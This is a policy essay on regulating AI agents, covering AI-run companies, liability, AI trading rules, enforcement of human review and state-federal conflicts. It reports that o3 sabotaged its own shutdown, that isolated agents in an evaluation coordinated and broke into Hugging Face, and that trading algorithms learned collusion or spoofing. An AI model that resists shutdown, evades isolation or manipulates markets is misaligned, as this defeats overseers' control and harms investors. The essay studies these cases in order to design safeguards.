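| Human controller or ownership register, without personal liability | 1 | 100 |
| Pooled liability for the owner's 100 companies | 50 | 100 |
| Compulsory insurance, from an insurer with 250 available | 50 | 350 |
| Liability of a developer with 4,900 available, if its model was defective | 50 | 5,000 |

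British companies must have at least one human director, and Delaware corporations must have human directors. Requiring LLCs to have a human controller would similarly outlaw those with nobody in charge. But an owner could pay someone to hold the post and do nothing, so the law should require the controller to have the power to stop the AI agent and withdraw the company's assets. If the post stays empty for 30 days, the company should lose the right to trade.

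The Corporate Transparency Act is a US law on reporting company owners. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States, so an Ohio LLC doesn't have to report its owners. Only certain foreign companies still have to report. This exemption conflicts with BlockEden.xyz's assumption that the Act applies to companies like Manfred's.

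The tax and banking checks remain. *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, by the law firm Nossaman, says the IRS wants a responsible party partly to reduce the number of "zombie entities" with no living contact. Companies must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, but if the programmer in Bayern's example resigns, nobody may be left to report it. A register would work better if the named owner had to confirm their role every year and banks had to freeze the company's account when the confirmation didn't arrive.

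Zucca proposes combining the liability of companies under common control. Courts don't reliably do this on their own. In a 1966 New York case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the owner of a taxi fleet had divided it among ten companies with two cabs each and insured each cab for the legal minimum of $10,000. The state's highest court held that an injured pedestrian had not alleged enough to hold the owner personally liable.

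A statute could require companies under the same control to pool their liability, but owners have legitimate reasons to separate a sound business from a risky one. One compromise is to pool liability only for claims by people who had no chance to check the company's finances, such as an injured pedestrian. A bank that lends to the company can ask for guarantees. The law should also define control by who can direct the agents and receive their profits. Otherwise, an owner could avoid pooling by registering each company in a different relative's name.

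**Insurance.** Compulsory insurance can pay victims even when the company is poor, and insurers can charge more to cover dangerous agents. But this insurance may be hard to buy. RSE Magazine reports that 2,369 filings to exclude generative AI from insurance policies were in force in 49 states by mid-2026, though that figure doesn't measure how many policies contain the exclusions. Shared defects are also difficult to insure, for the reason Zucca gives. American nuclear law offers a partial model. Each reactor operator buys its own insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. AI developers could finance a similar second layer of coverage.

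**Exchanges and wallet providers.** An agent that holds its own key can send cryptocurrency without an exchange, but it usually needs one to convert it to dollars. The law could require exchanges to link every agent's account to a verified person and to freeze the account when a court orders it. This would work less well for companies that only supply wallet software, because they don't hold the keys and can't stop a payment.

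Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar, and a 2025 US law requires their issuers to be able to freeze them under a lawful order. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. A legislature could therefore let agents hold stablecoins from regulated issuers and require a human co-signature for other cryptocurrencies. It could enforce this rule only against owners and providers it can find.

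## Restricting AI trading in financial markets

A ban on AI ownership would not stop agents from trading with other people's money, so a legislature that wants to limit AI trading needs a separate rule. It could build on existing rules, since Europe and the United States already regulate automated trading, whether or not the software uses AI.

### Defining AI trading

Computers already place a large share of all orders. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A ban based on this definition would cover a simple program that sells a share when it falls below €90. It would also cover the software used by market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day so that other investors can trade when they want.

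A narrower ban has to distinguish between several kinds of software. A program with fixed rules follows rules that a person wrote. A learning system adjusts its own rules by trial and error, for example to find the cheapest way to sell a million shares in a day. An AI agent can choose the whole strategy from an instruction as vague as "make my savings grow".

These categories overlap in practice. A firm could retrain a learning system every night and freeze it during trading hours, so that it follows fixed rules each day. An agent could also write a fixed-rule program to do the trading. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes AI assistants that build automated strategies from simple written prompts. A law that applied only to the program sending the orders would not cover the agent that designed it.

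A better legal definition of AI trading would be trading under a strategy that software chose or changed without a person's approval. This would leave out most market makers' fixed programs but cover the retrained system, unless someone approved each night's version.

The definition matters more now that small investors can use AI agents. Moomoo, a trading platform, opened to AI agents in April 2026. Its US chief executive, whose company sells the service, estimated that agents could handle about 20% of the platform's trading volume by the end of the year.

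### Four possible restrictions

A ban on AI systems trading for their own accounts would prohibit almost nothing if courts read it literally, because AI systems can't own accounts under current law. To have much effect, it would have to cover crypto wallets that only an agent controls and companies that no human directs. Even then, it would still allow an agent to manage a pension fund's billions, which could do far more damage to a market.

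**A named human for each system.** In the UK, firms already have to certify that the people who approve or monitor their trading algorithms are fit for the job. Finder's *What happens to your money* examined the disclosures of five retail brokerage platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

However, the person responsible for an AI agent's trades doesn't necessarily control them. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, customers of the US broker Robinhood get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. But Robinhood warns that agents' strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer who reads the notification an hour later is responsible for a trade she had no chance to prevent. A law that holds a person responsible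 for an agent's trades should therefore also require an automatic limit that works without that person's intervention.

**Human approval of strategies and limits.** A person would decide what the agent may trade, how much it may hold and how much it may lose, and the agent would place orders within those limits. This avoids the problem of speed, as the warship officer's advance instructions do. But a learning system may trade differently a month after someone approved it, so approval should lapse after a substantial update or when the system's behaviour moves outside the range the firm tested.

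**Caps on positions or speed** don't require a definition of AI. American regulators already limit how large a position one trader may hold in some commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity later at a set price. The US stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the fastest traders' advantage but is too short for a person to intervene. Like a spending limit, a cap on positions has to cover all the agents one person controls.

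The most workable rule probably combines human approval of the strategy with caps that the agent can't change. Existing European law already resembles this.

### Controls on automated trading today

Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade using algorithms to have effective risk controls and to notify their regulator, which can demand a description of their strategies. A supporting technical standard from 2017 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. The firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

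Once trading starts, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee restarts it. Real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill switch, defined here as the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which doesn't reverse completed trades.

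In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers with direct access to a stock market. A broker must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit and capital limits, as well as erroneous or duplicate orders. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule covers customers' trading as well as the broker's own, so orders from a private investor's AI agent must also pass through the broker's controls.

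In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation AT, which would have made some trading firms register, required risk controls at several levels, and let officials inspect source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to handing over their code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three principles, under which exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before executing them, and promptly report significant disruptions.

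The principles apply to every electronic order, so nobody has to decide what counts as an algorithm. Their weakness is that each exchange sees only its own market. A faulty agent could stay within the limits of five exchanges and still build a total position five times as large as any one of them would allow.

### The Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight was adding new code to eight servers that sent orders to the market, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old trading function, so on the missed server it turned the old function back on.

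That function divided each customer order into smaller ones. It had once counted the shares bought and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

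Knight's loss averages about $10 million a minute, but it did not build up at a steady rate, because it came from the positions Knight was left with. The table uses this average to compare ways of stopping the system.

| Response | Time until the system stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| A person stops it after five minutes | 5 minutes | $51 million |
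| An automatic stop at a $5 million loss | 29 seconds | $5 million |
| An automatic stop at $2 million in positions | under 1 second | $140,000 |

The last row uses the $2 million limit that Knight had already set on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. Positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. But the account also held positions from other sources, so such a low limit might have interrupted normal business. A loss limit has different weaknesses, because it needs up-to-date prices and a firm can lose more while it sells what it holds.

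Assuming that a person would respond within five minutes is also optimistic. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

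Knight's software followed fixed rules, so a ban on AI trading would not have prevented this. Rule 15c3-5 did apply, and Knight had broken it. The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first enforcement action under the rule, for $12 million. A $12 million penalty is unlikely to change the behaviour of a firm that ignores a possible $460 million loss. Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

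### Warnings from regulators and central banks

A limit on each firm can't prevent many firms' agents from doing the same thing at once. Suppose 200 agents each hold $50 million of the same stock and must sell it all if the price falls by 5%. Each agent complies with its own limit, but together they try to sell $10 billion. A safer limit would stop an agent from opening new positions but not force it to sell.

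The Bank of England has been especially concerned about AI trading. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, said she expected AI agents to devise and carry out trading strategies. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank was considering kill switches or circuit breakers that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse.

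US stock markets already pause when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. To use a switch for faulty AI, someone would have to identify the cause of a crash while it was happening, which is much harder than measuring a fall in prices. Breeden also said that firms mostly use autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, so the danger is still largely a prediction.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In an assessment later that month, the committee examined what could happen when several agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

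American regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 report that AI agents could act without approval or go beyond what a user intended. It recommended that brokers track agents' actions and work out where agents need human oversight. In June 2026, House Democrats asked the SEC for its view of retail trading agents (Jarvis (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). In October, the head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, which might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

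Trading agents that people build for themselves are harder to restrict. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that nobody in Sweden is responsible for supervising them. These agents usually need a broker to reach the stock market, so the broker is the most practical place to apply a limit.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms can also cause harm when they work as their owners hoped. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated traders learned to compete less with one another, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

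A simplified version of their market shows why holding back is profitable. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 each |
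| One breaks the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more, but each trader has an incentive to break it. People who sell to the cartel get $2 less per share, and the price is further from the true value.

Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with two algorithms that used Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm kept a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. It knew the asset's true value, along with the price and true value from the previous round, and chose one of 15 order sizes. This gives 3,100 situations and 46,500 entries. After each trade, it updated one entry:

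new value = 0.99 × old value + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

An entry of 10 would rise to 10.005 if the trade earned 1 and the best next entry was also 10. The algorithms often chose at random at first, then relied increasingly on the entries with the highest values. Other simulated participants placed random orders, bought more when prices were low, or set the price. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each market, continuing each until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

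When there was little random trading and many investors paid no attention to news, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could make, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. They seemed to sustain these profits by retaliating against heavy trading. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade heavily for a single round, it gained and the other lost. In the next round both traded heavily and lost, then gradually reduced their trading again. Without access to the previous price, the algorithms couldn't detect heavy trading, and the extra profit disappeared.

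When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms still made extra profits, but they didn't retaliate. After an unlucky loss on a large order, an algorithm avoided large orders, so it never learned that they were usually worthwhile. If it made a lucky gain instead, it repeated the order until its estimate of the order's profit became more realistic. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them both. In either kind of market, more collusion made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price.

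It isn't clear how much of this would happen in a real market. The algorithms knew the true value exactly, the main experiments used only two of them, and collusion weakened as the researchers added more. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Firms can train algorithms faster in simulated markets, but two firms that train separately may not learn to cooperate with each other. The study was a working paper without peer review, and by July 2025 the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it.

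Better algorithms may need less training to reach prices above the competitive level. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites 2026 research in which a more modern method did so with much less training than Q-learning. That research was about selling products, where rivals' prices are easier to see than other traders' orders are in financial markets.

Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so traders without any agreement or intent can't be colluding. He has a point about the definition, and it matters for deciding whether anyone deserves punishment, but the seller in the example loses $2 a share whether or not the trading is called collusion.

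### Why manipulation law fits badly

Joseph Hall (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities law often assumes an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. The clearest example is the American ban on spoofing in futures markets. Spoofing is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it, usually to create a false impression of demand.

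In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first trader criminally convicted of spoofing. Prosecutors could prove his intent because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work as decoys. Suppose a learning agent discovers spoofing by itself. It places an order to buy 10,000 shares, which raises the price by two cents, sells 5,000 shares it already owns for an extra $100, and cancels the order. Doing this 1,000 times a day makes $100,000, but no programmer asked for it and no email describes the plan.

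The law can still apply in that case. Some American rules against fraud and manipulation also cover recklessness, and a firm that notices the pattern and leaves the agent running has made a human decision. Courts could also impute intent, as Gervais and Nay recommend. But a firm could protect itself by not looking too closely, so it should have a duty to monitor its agents for such patterns.

European law relies less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, so a regulator can fine the firm without proving what anyone intended. This is a better way to regulate agents that learn to spoof, though it can also penalize a firm for an honest mistake. Regulators could impose a smaller penalty in such cases.

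Neither the rules against false signals nor competition law fits the simulated collusion well. An algorithm that buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 sends no false signal, because its order is a real attempt to buy 3,000. Competition law depends on finding an agreement, or at least communication, between rivals.

Requiring firms to test their algorithms before deployment might work better than creating a new offence. A firm could repeat Dou and colleagues' experiment by running its algorithm against others, forcing one to trade heavily for a round, and checking whether the rest retaliate. This would detect collusion that depends on punishment, but not collusion that comes from excessive caution. To detect the second kind, the firm would have to compare the algorithms' profits with the competitive level, which is easy in a simulation but very difficult in a real market, where nobody knows an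 asset's true value.

### Lost liquidity and the move to crypto

Restrictions on automated trading can make trading more expensive for other investors too. In April 2012, a change to Canada's regulatory fees made it more expensive to send large numbers of orders and cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that this traffic fell by 30% and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. If the gap on a share was originally 10 cents, the wider gap would raise the cost of buying and later selling 1,000 shares from $100 to $109.

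This is good evidence against a broad ban on algorithms. It is weaker evidence against a ban only on agents that choose their own strategies, because market makers could still use programs that people had approved. A narrow ban would do more harm if learning systems became much better at making markets. But if they also learned to collude, as they did in the simulations, restricting them could improve liquidity.

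Traders might also move their agents to crypto exchanges, some of which are programs that anyone with a wallet can use. These exchanges often have no broker to check orders or enforce a loss limit. In February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead gave away everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account, within three days of its launch, according to Finder. Nobody has measured how many traders would move, and those who want to own ordinary shares have a reason to stay.

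That reason may weaken as shares become available on blockchains. On 17 September 2026, the SEC issued an order allowing certain venues to trade tokenised shares (blockchain versions of ordinary shares) for five years. According to Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), these venues must admit only approved participants. A regulator could therefore require them to identify agents and apply limits before granting access. The order doesn't cover crypto assets that merely follow a share's price, and an agent could use those to bet on the same company elsewhere. A restriction on AI trading should also cover these substitutes, and it should apply to the person who runs the agent wherever it trades.

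## Enforcing the limits within and across jurisdictions

When an insurer refuses a family's kitchen claim, the family gets the same letter whether a claims handler studied the file, approved the refusal without opening the file, or never saw the claim. To enforce a limit on AI decisions, a regulator has to find out which of these happened, identify who is responsible, and impose a penalty larger than the amount the company saved by breaking the rule. This is harder when the company or its software is in another state or country.

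### Detecting automated decisions and nominal review

European authorities learn of breaches from companies' own reports, from outsiders and from investigations, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it can link the incident to the system. That link is hard to establish for agents, because the harm may come from a model, a tool and a setting that belong to different companies. The provider must also investigate the incident, but has no specific duty to report its findings. Employers will also rarely treat it as an incident when a clerk signs refusals without reading them.

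Regulators who wait for complaints may learn of few violations. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish bias audits of software that plays a large part in hiring. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have broken the law, since employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part to be covered. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while his own auditors found at least 17 possible cases.

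Logs are better evidence, but the company under suspicion usually keeps them. A regulator can compare them with records kept for other purposes, such as payroll and tax records. If an insurer refuses 40,000 claims a month and names six reviewers who each have 130 hours a month for this work, they have about 70 seconds per refusal. The insurer could falsify the times in its review log, but to hide the shortage of reviewers it would also have to invent employees, salaries and tax payments.

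Patterns in the log can help too. A reviewer who reads the evidence takes longer over an 80-page file than a two-page one, so similar times for both suggest that she isn't reading it. Refusals sent seconds after an application, at any hour of the night, suggest that nobody was involved. These patterns can have innocent explanations, so they are better for choosing which companies to inspect than for proving a breach. At the inspection, the regulator could run a seeded-error test.

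Under EU law, authorities can inspect premises without warning, demand documents and datasets, and in some cases see source code, but they have few staff to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Commission's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and that a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national body. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at leading AI companies' European offices. The staffing shortage is a serious problem for evaluating advanced models, but it matters less for catching nominal review, since an ordinary auditor can compare a payroll with a log.

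The reviewers know most about how they work. A former company doctor was one of the sources for the reporting on Cigna's batches of refusals. EU law protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, but a reviewer may still keep quiet because she signed the refusals herself. A sign-off law should therefore protect her from penalties if she reports the practice. It could also pay her. American securities law, for example, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

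### Enforcement so far

One of the clearest rulings on nominal human review comes from the Netherlands. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The company said that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified the reviewers were. The two courts differed largely over what Uber had to prove, which supports putting the burden of proof on the deployer, as the model clause does.

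In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to get a human to reconsider automated decisions about their work. The authority investigated again after a rider died in a road accident and the company sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly because human review was still missing.

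Regulators in Berlin and Hamburg have also fined financial companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. The fines were €300,000 in Berlin in 2023 and €492,000 in Hamburg in 2025. A failure to explain is easier to prove than a careless human review.

The AI Act's human oversight rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet paid a fine under them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach, although they can sue under other EU laws. Enforcement of the Act itself will therefore depend almost entirely on the authorities.

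### Identifying which AI acted

*How to Count AIs* uses a story set in 2030 to illustrate a further problem. A man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and uses a mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. One log records that a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

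The article distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action an AI system takes to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so the law can penalise the agent that caused harm.

The argument for thick identity is that even careful owners can't predict or watch everything an agent does. The article compares holding only owners liable to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but not the employee, who could have prevented it most easily. Owners may also be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

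This analogy works only if agents respond to penalties as employees do, and there is little evidence that they do. In a Palisade Research experiment cited in the article, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed. This may be because some models treat their copies partly as themselves, or only because they are sensitive to wording.

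Most of these restrictions can be enforced with thin identity, which links an AI agent to the person or company behind it. A duty to review refusals falls on the insurer, and a ban on AI ownership requires a human or company owner. In both cases the regulator needs to find that person or company, and doesn't need to identify the agent's own goals.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about that instance. *How to Count AIs* proposes a public registry for the AI-run companies it recommends. Each company would have a human owner and a private key, which its AI agent would use to sign every transaction. The other party's computer would check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks a website's identity. The registry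 could also record limits, for example that an agent may commit its company to at most $10,000 and only until June. The other party wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

As with spending limits, the registry would have to add up everything signed under one company's authority. Otherwise, 17 copies of an agent with a $10,000 limit could commit the company to $170,000. Splitting an agent into specialists or replacing its model doesn't matter as long as each part signs with a key traceable to the same owner. Identifiers should therefore be tied to the permission to act rather than to the software, which changes too easily.

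A copy that escapes without a key could still do harm if someone sold it computing power. *How to Count AIs* argues that most sellers would prefer a registered buyer they could sue, so unregistered copies would struggle to operate. That is plausible for ordinary businesses, but a copy with a stolen key would pass the check until the owner cancelled the key.

The article argues that voluntary registration is unlikely to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, some agents will lie about who they are, and some customers prefer not to know. The article therefore proposes requiring agents to register and businesses to check them, perhaps with joint liability for businesses that don't. A lighter version of the proposal would start with high-risk fields such as finance and health care. This seems the better first step, because banks and brokers, unlike corner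 shops, already verify their customers.

### Dividing responsibility

Even when every party can be identified, each may be able to blame another. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the specified ones. Suppose the provider's manual recommends two reviewers for every refusal of a large claim, but the insurer assigns one person, who approves 300 refusals an hour. The provider has met its obligation, and the insurer can argue that the recommendation wasn't binding. A statute should require the deployer to follow the provider's measures or prove that its own measures work equally well.

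The family should be able to claim from the deployer first, since the deployer chose the system, set the reviewer's workload and is easy to find. The deployer could then recover money from the provider if a defect caused the error, for instance if the software hid a photograph from the reviewer. Someone who runs an agent for private purposes should answer for the instructions they gave and any safeguards they switched off. The reviewer should be personally liable only for deliberate dishonesty, such as recording that she read files she never opened when she had time to read them. Broader liability would make her take the blame for failures she had little control over.

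A new Connecticut law prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

### Choosing a penalty

The main penalties would have different effects on an insurer whose reviewer approved 300 refusals unread:

| Penalty | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The insurer pays the state. | The families get nothing. |
| Strict liability | The insurer compensates families for wrongful refusals, even if it took care. | Families have to bring claims, and many won't. |
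| Voided decisions | The refusals have no effect, and the insurer must decide the claims again. | It can harm third parties, such as someone who has already been given the job. |
| Loss of licence | The insurer may no longer use the system, or may no longer sell insurance. | Customers who did nothing wrong may lose their cover. |

Whether a fine deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. The 167 reviewers in the earlier staffing example would cost about €6.7 million a year at €40,000 each, more than either of Foodinho's fines. An insurer with a 5% chance of being caught each year would save money by doing without them unless the fine exceeded about €134 million. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It reaches €134 million only for companies with a turnover of about €4.5 billion or more.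 If inspections raised the chance of being caught to 25%, a fine of €27 million would be enough.

Penalties per violation can be much too low. Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, an employer that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000.

Strict liability has a different gap in Europe, where a new EU directive on defective products excludes purely financial losses. The directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they can claim only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A family may have a claim under the directive if an AI heating controller sets fire to their kitchen, but not if an AI agent wrongly refuses to pay for the kitchen, because that loss is purely financial.

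Voiding the decision, as the model clause provides, is usually the best remedy for a refusal that no human reviewed, because it also helps families who never complained. Fines are more useful for breaches that nobody can undo, and a regulator should suspend the system if the company repeats them.

All these penalties work on people, but software can exceed a legal limit without anyone deciding to break the law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Breaking into computers was already illegal, but that did not stop the agents. The law should therefore also require deployers to withhold any passwords, network connections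 and payment rights that an agent doesn't need, using controls the agent can't change. A kill switch is a weaker safeguard because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, someone has to foresee the events that should trigger it, and some actions can't be reversed.

### Companies from other states

In the United States, the law of the state where a company was formed generally governs its internal affairs, such as who manages it and what duties its managers owe its owners. Most states also apply that law to decide whether the owners are liable for the company's debts.

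Suppose Delaware passes its draft bill on AI-run companies, and Ohio bans AI managers. A Delaware company run by an AI agent rents out diggers in Ohio, and one hits a gas main and causes an explosion. Ohio law would normally determine whether the company has to pay the victims. But Delaware law would determine whether they could collect from the company's owner, so Delaware's liability protection would apply in Ohio too.

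Ohio could still impose conditions. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the US Supreme Court held that a company from one state could make contracts in another unless the second state's law forbade it. Later decisions limit a state's power to exclude interstate business, but a state can require licences and insurance for many activities within its borders. Ohio could require anyone renting out diggers there to carry $5 million of insurance and name a human who can stop the machines.

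Rules about a company's internal organisation are harder to apply to companies incorporated elsewhere. California tries to apply parts of its company law to corporations that do most of their business there, but in 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court held that only Delaware law governed a shareholder vote in a Delaware corporation. A ban on AI managers will therefore cover more companies if it is a condition for doing a certain kind of business than if it is a rule of company law.

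### Federal challenges to state AI laws

State limits on AI also face opposition from the federal government. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

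An executive order can't cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without a similar statute for AI, the task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

A legal challenge can still have an effect without winning. On 9 April 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* explains that xAI considered the law compelled speech. xAI also objected that the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law forced companies to discriminate. Colorado replaced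 the law with a lighter one on 14 May, before any court had ruled on these arguments. Benesch attributes the repeal to industry pressure as well as the legal challenges.

Minnesota kept its law, which bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department supported the company. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, so the constitutional question remains open.

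A requirement that a human review insurance refusals should be easier to defend than either law. It regulates what an insurer does to its customers, which weakens the free speech argument against it. The objection that a state is regulating business in other states is also weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from elsewhere. A state that requires review of decisions about its own residents is in a similar legal position, wherever the insurer keeps its servers.

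In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. A policy statement isn't binding legislation, so a court would have to accept this theory too.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This makes a broad federal ban on state AI laws less likely. The main bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for deployers and users, so most human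 sign-off laws would survive even if the bill passed in its original form.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats don't have the 60 Senate votes they would normally need to end debate, or the two-thirds majorities to override a veto by Trump. Congress may therefore pass nothing, which would leave state laws in force and open to lawsuits.

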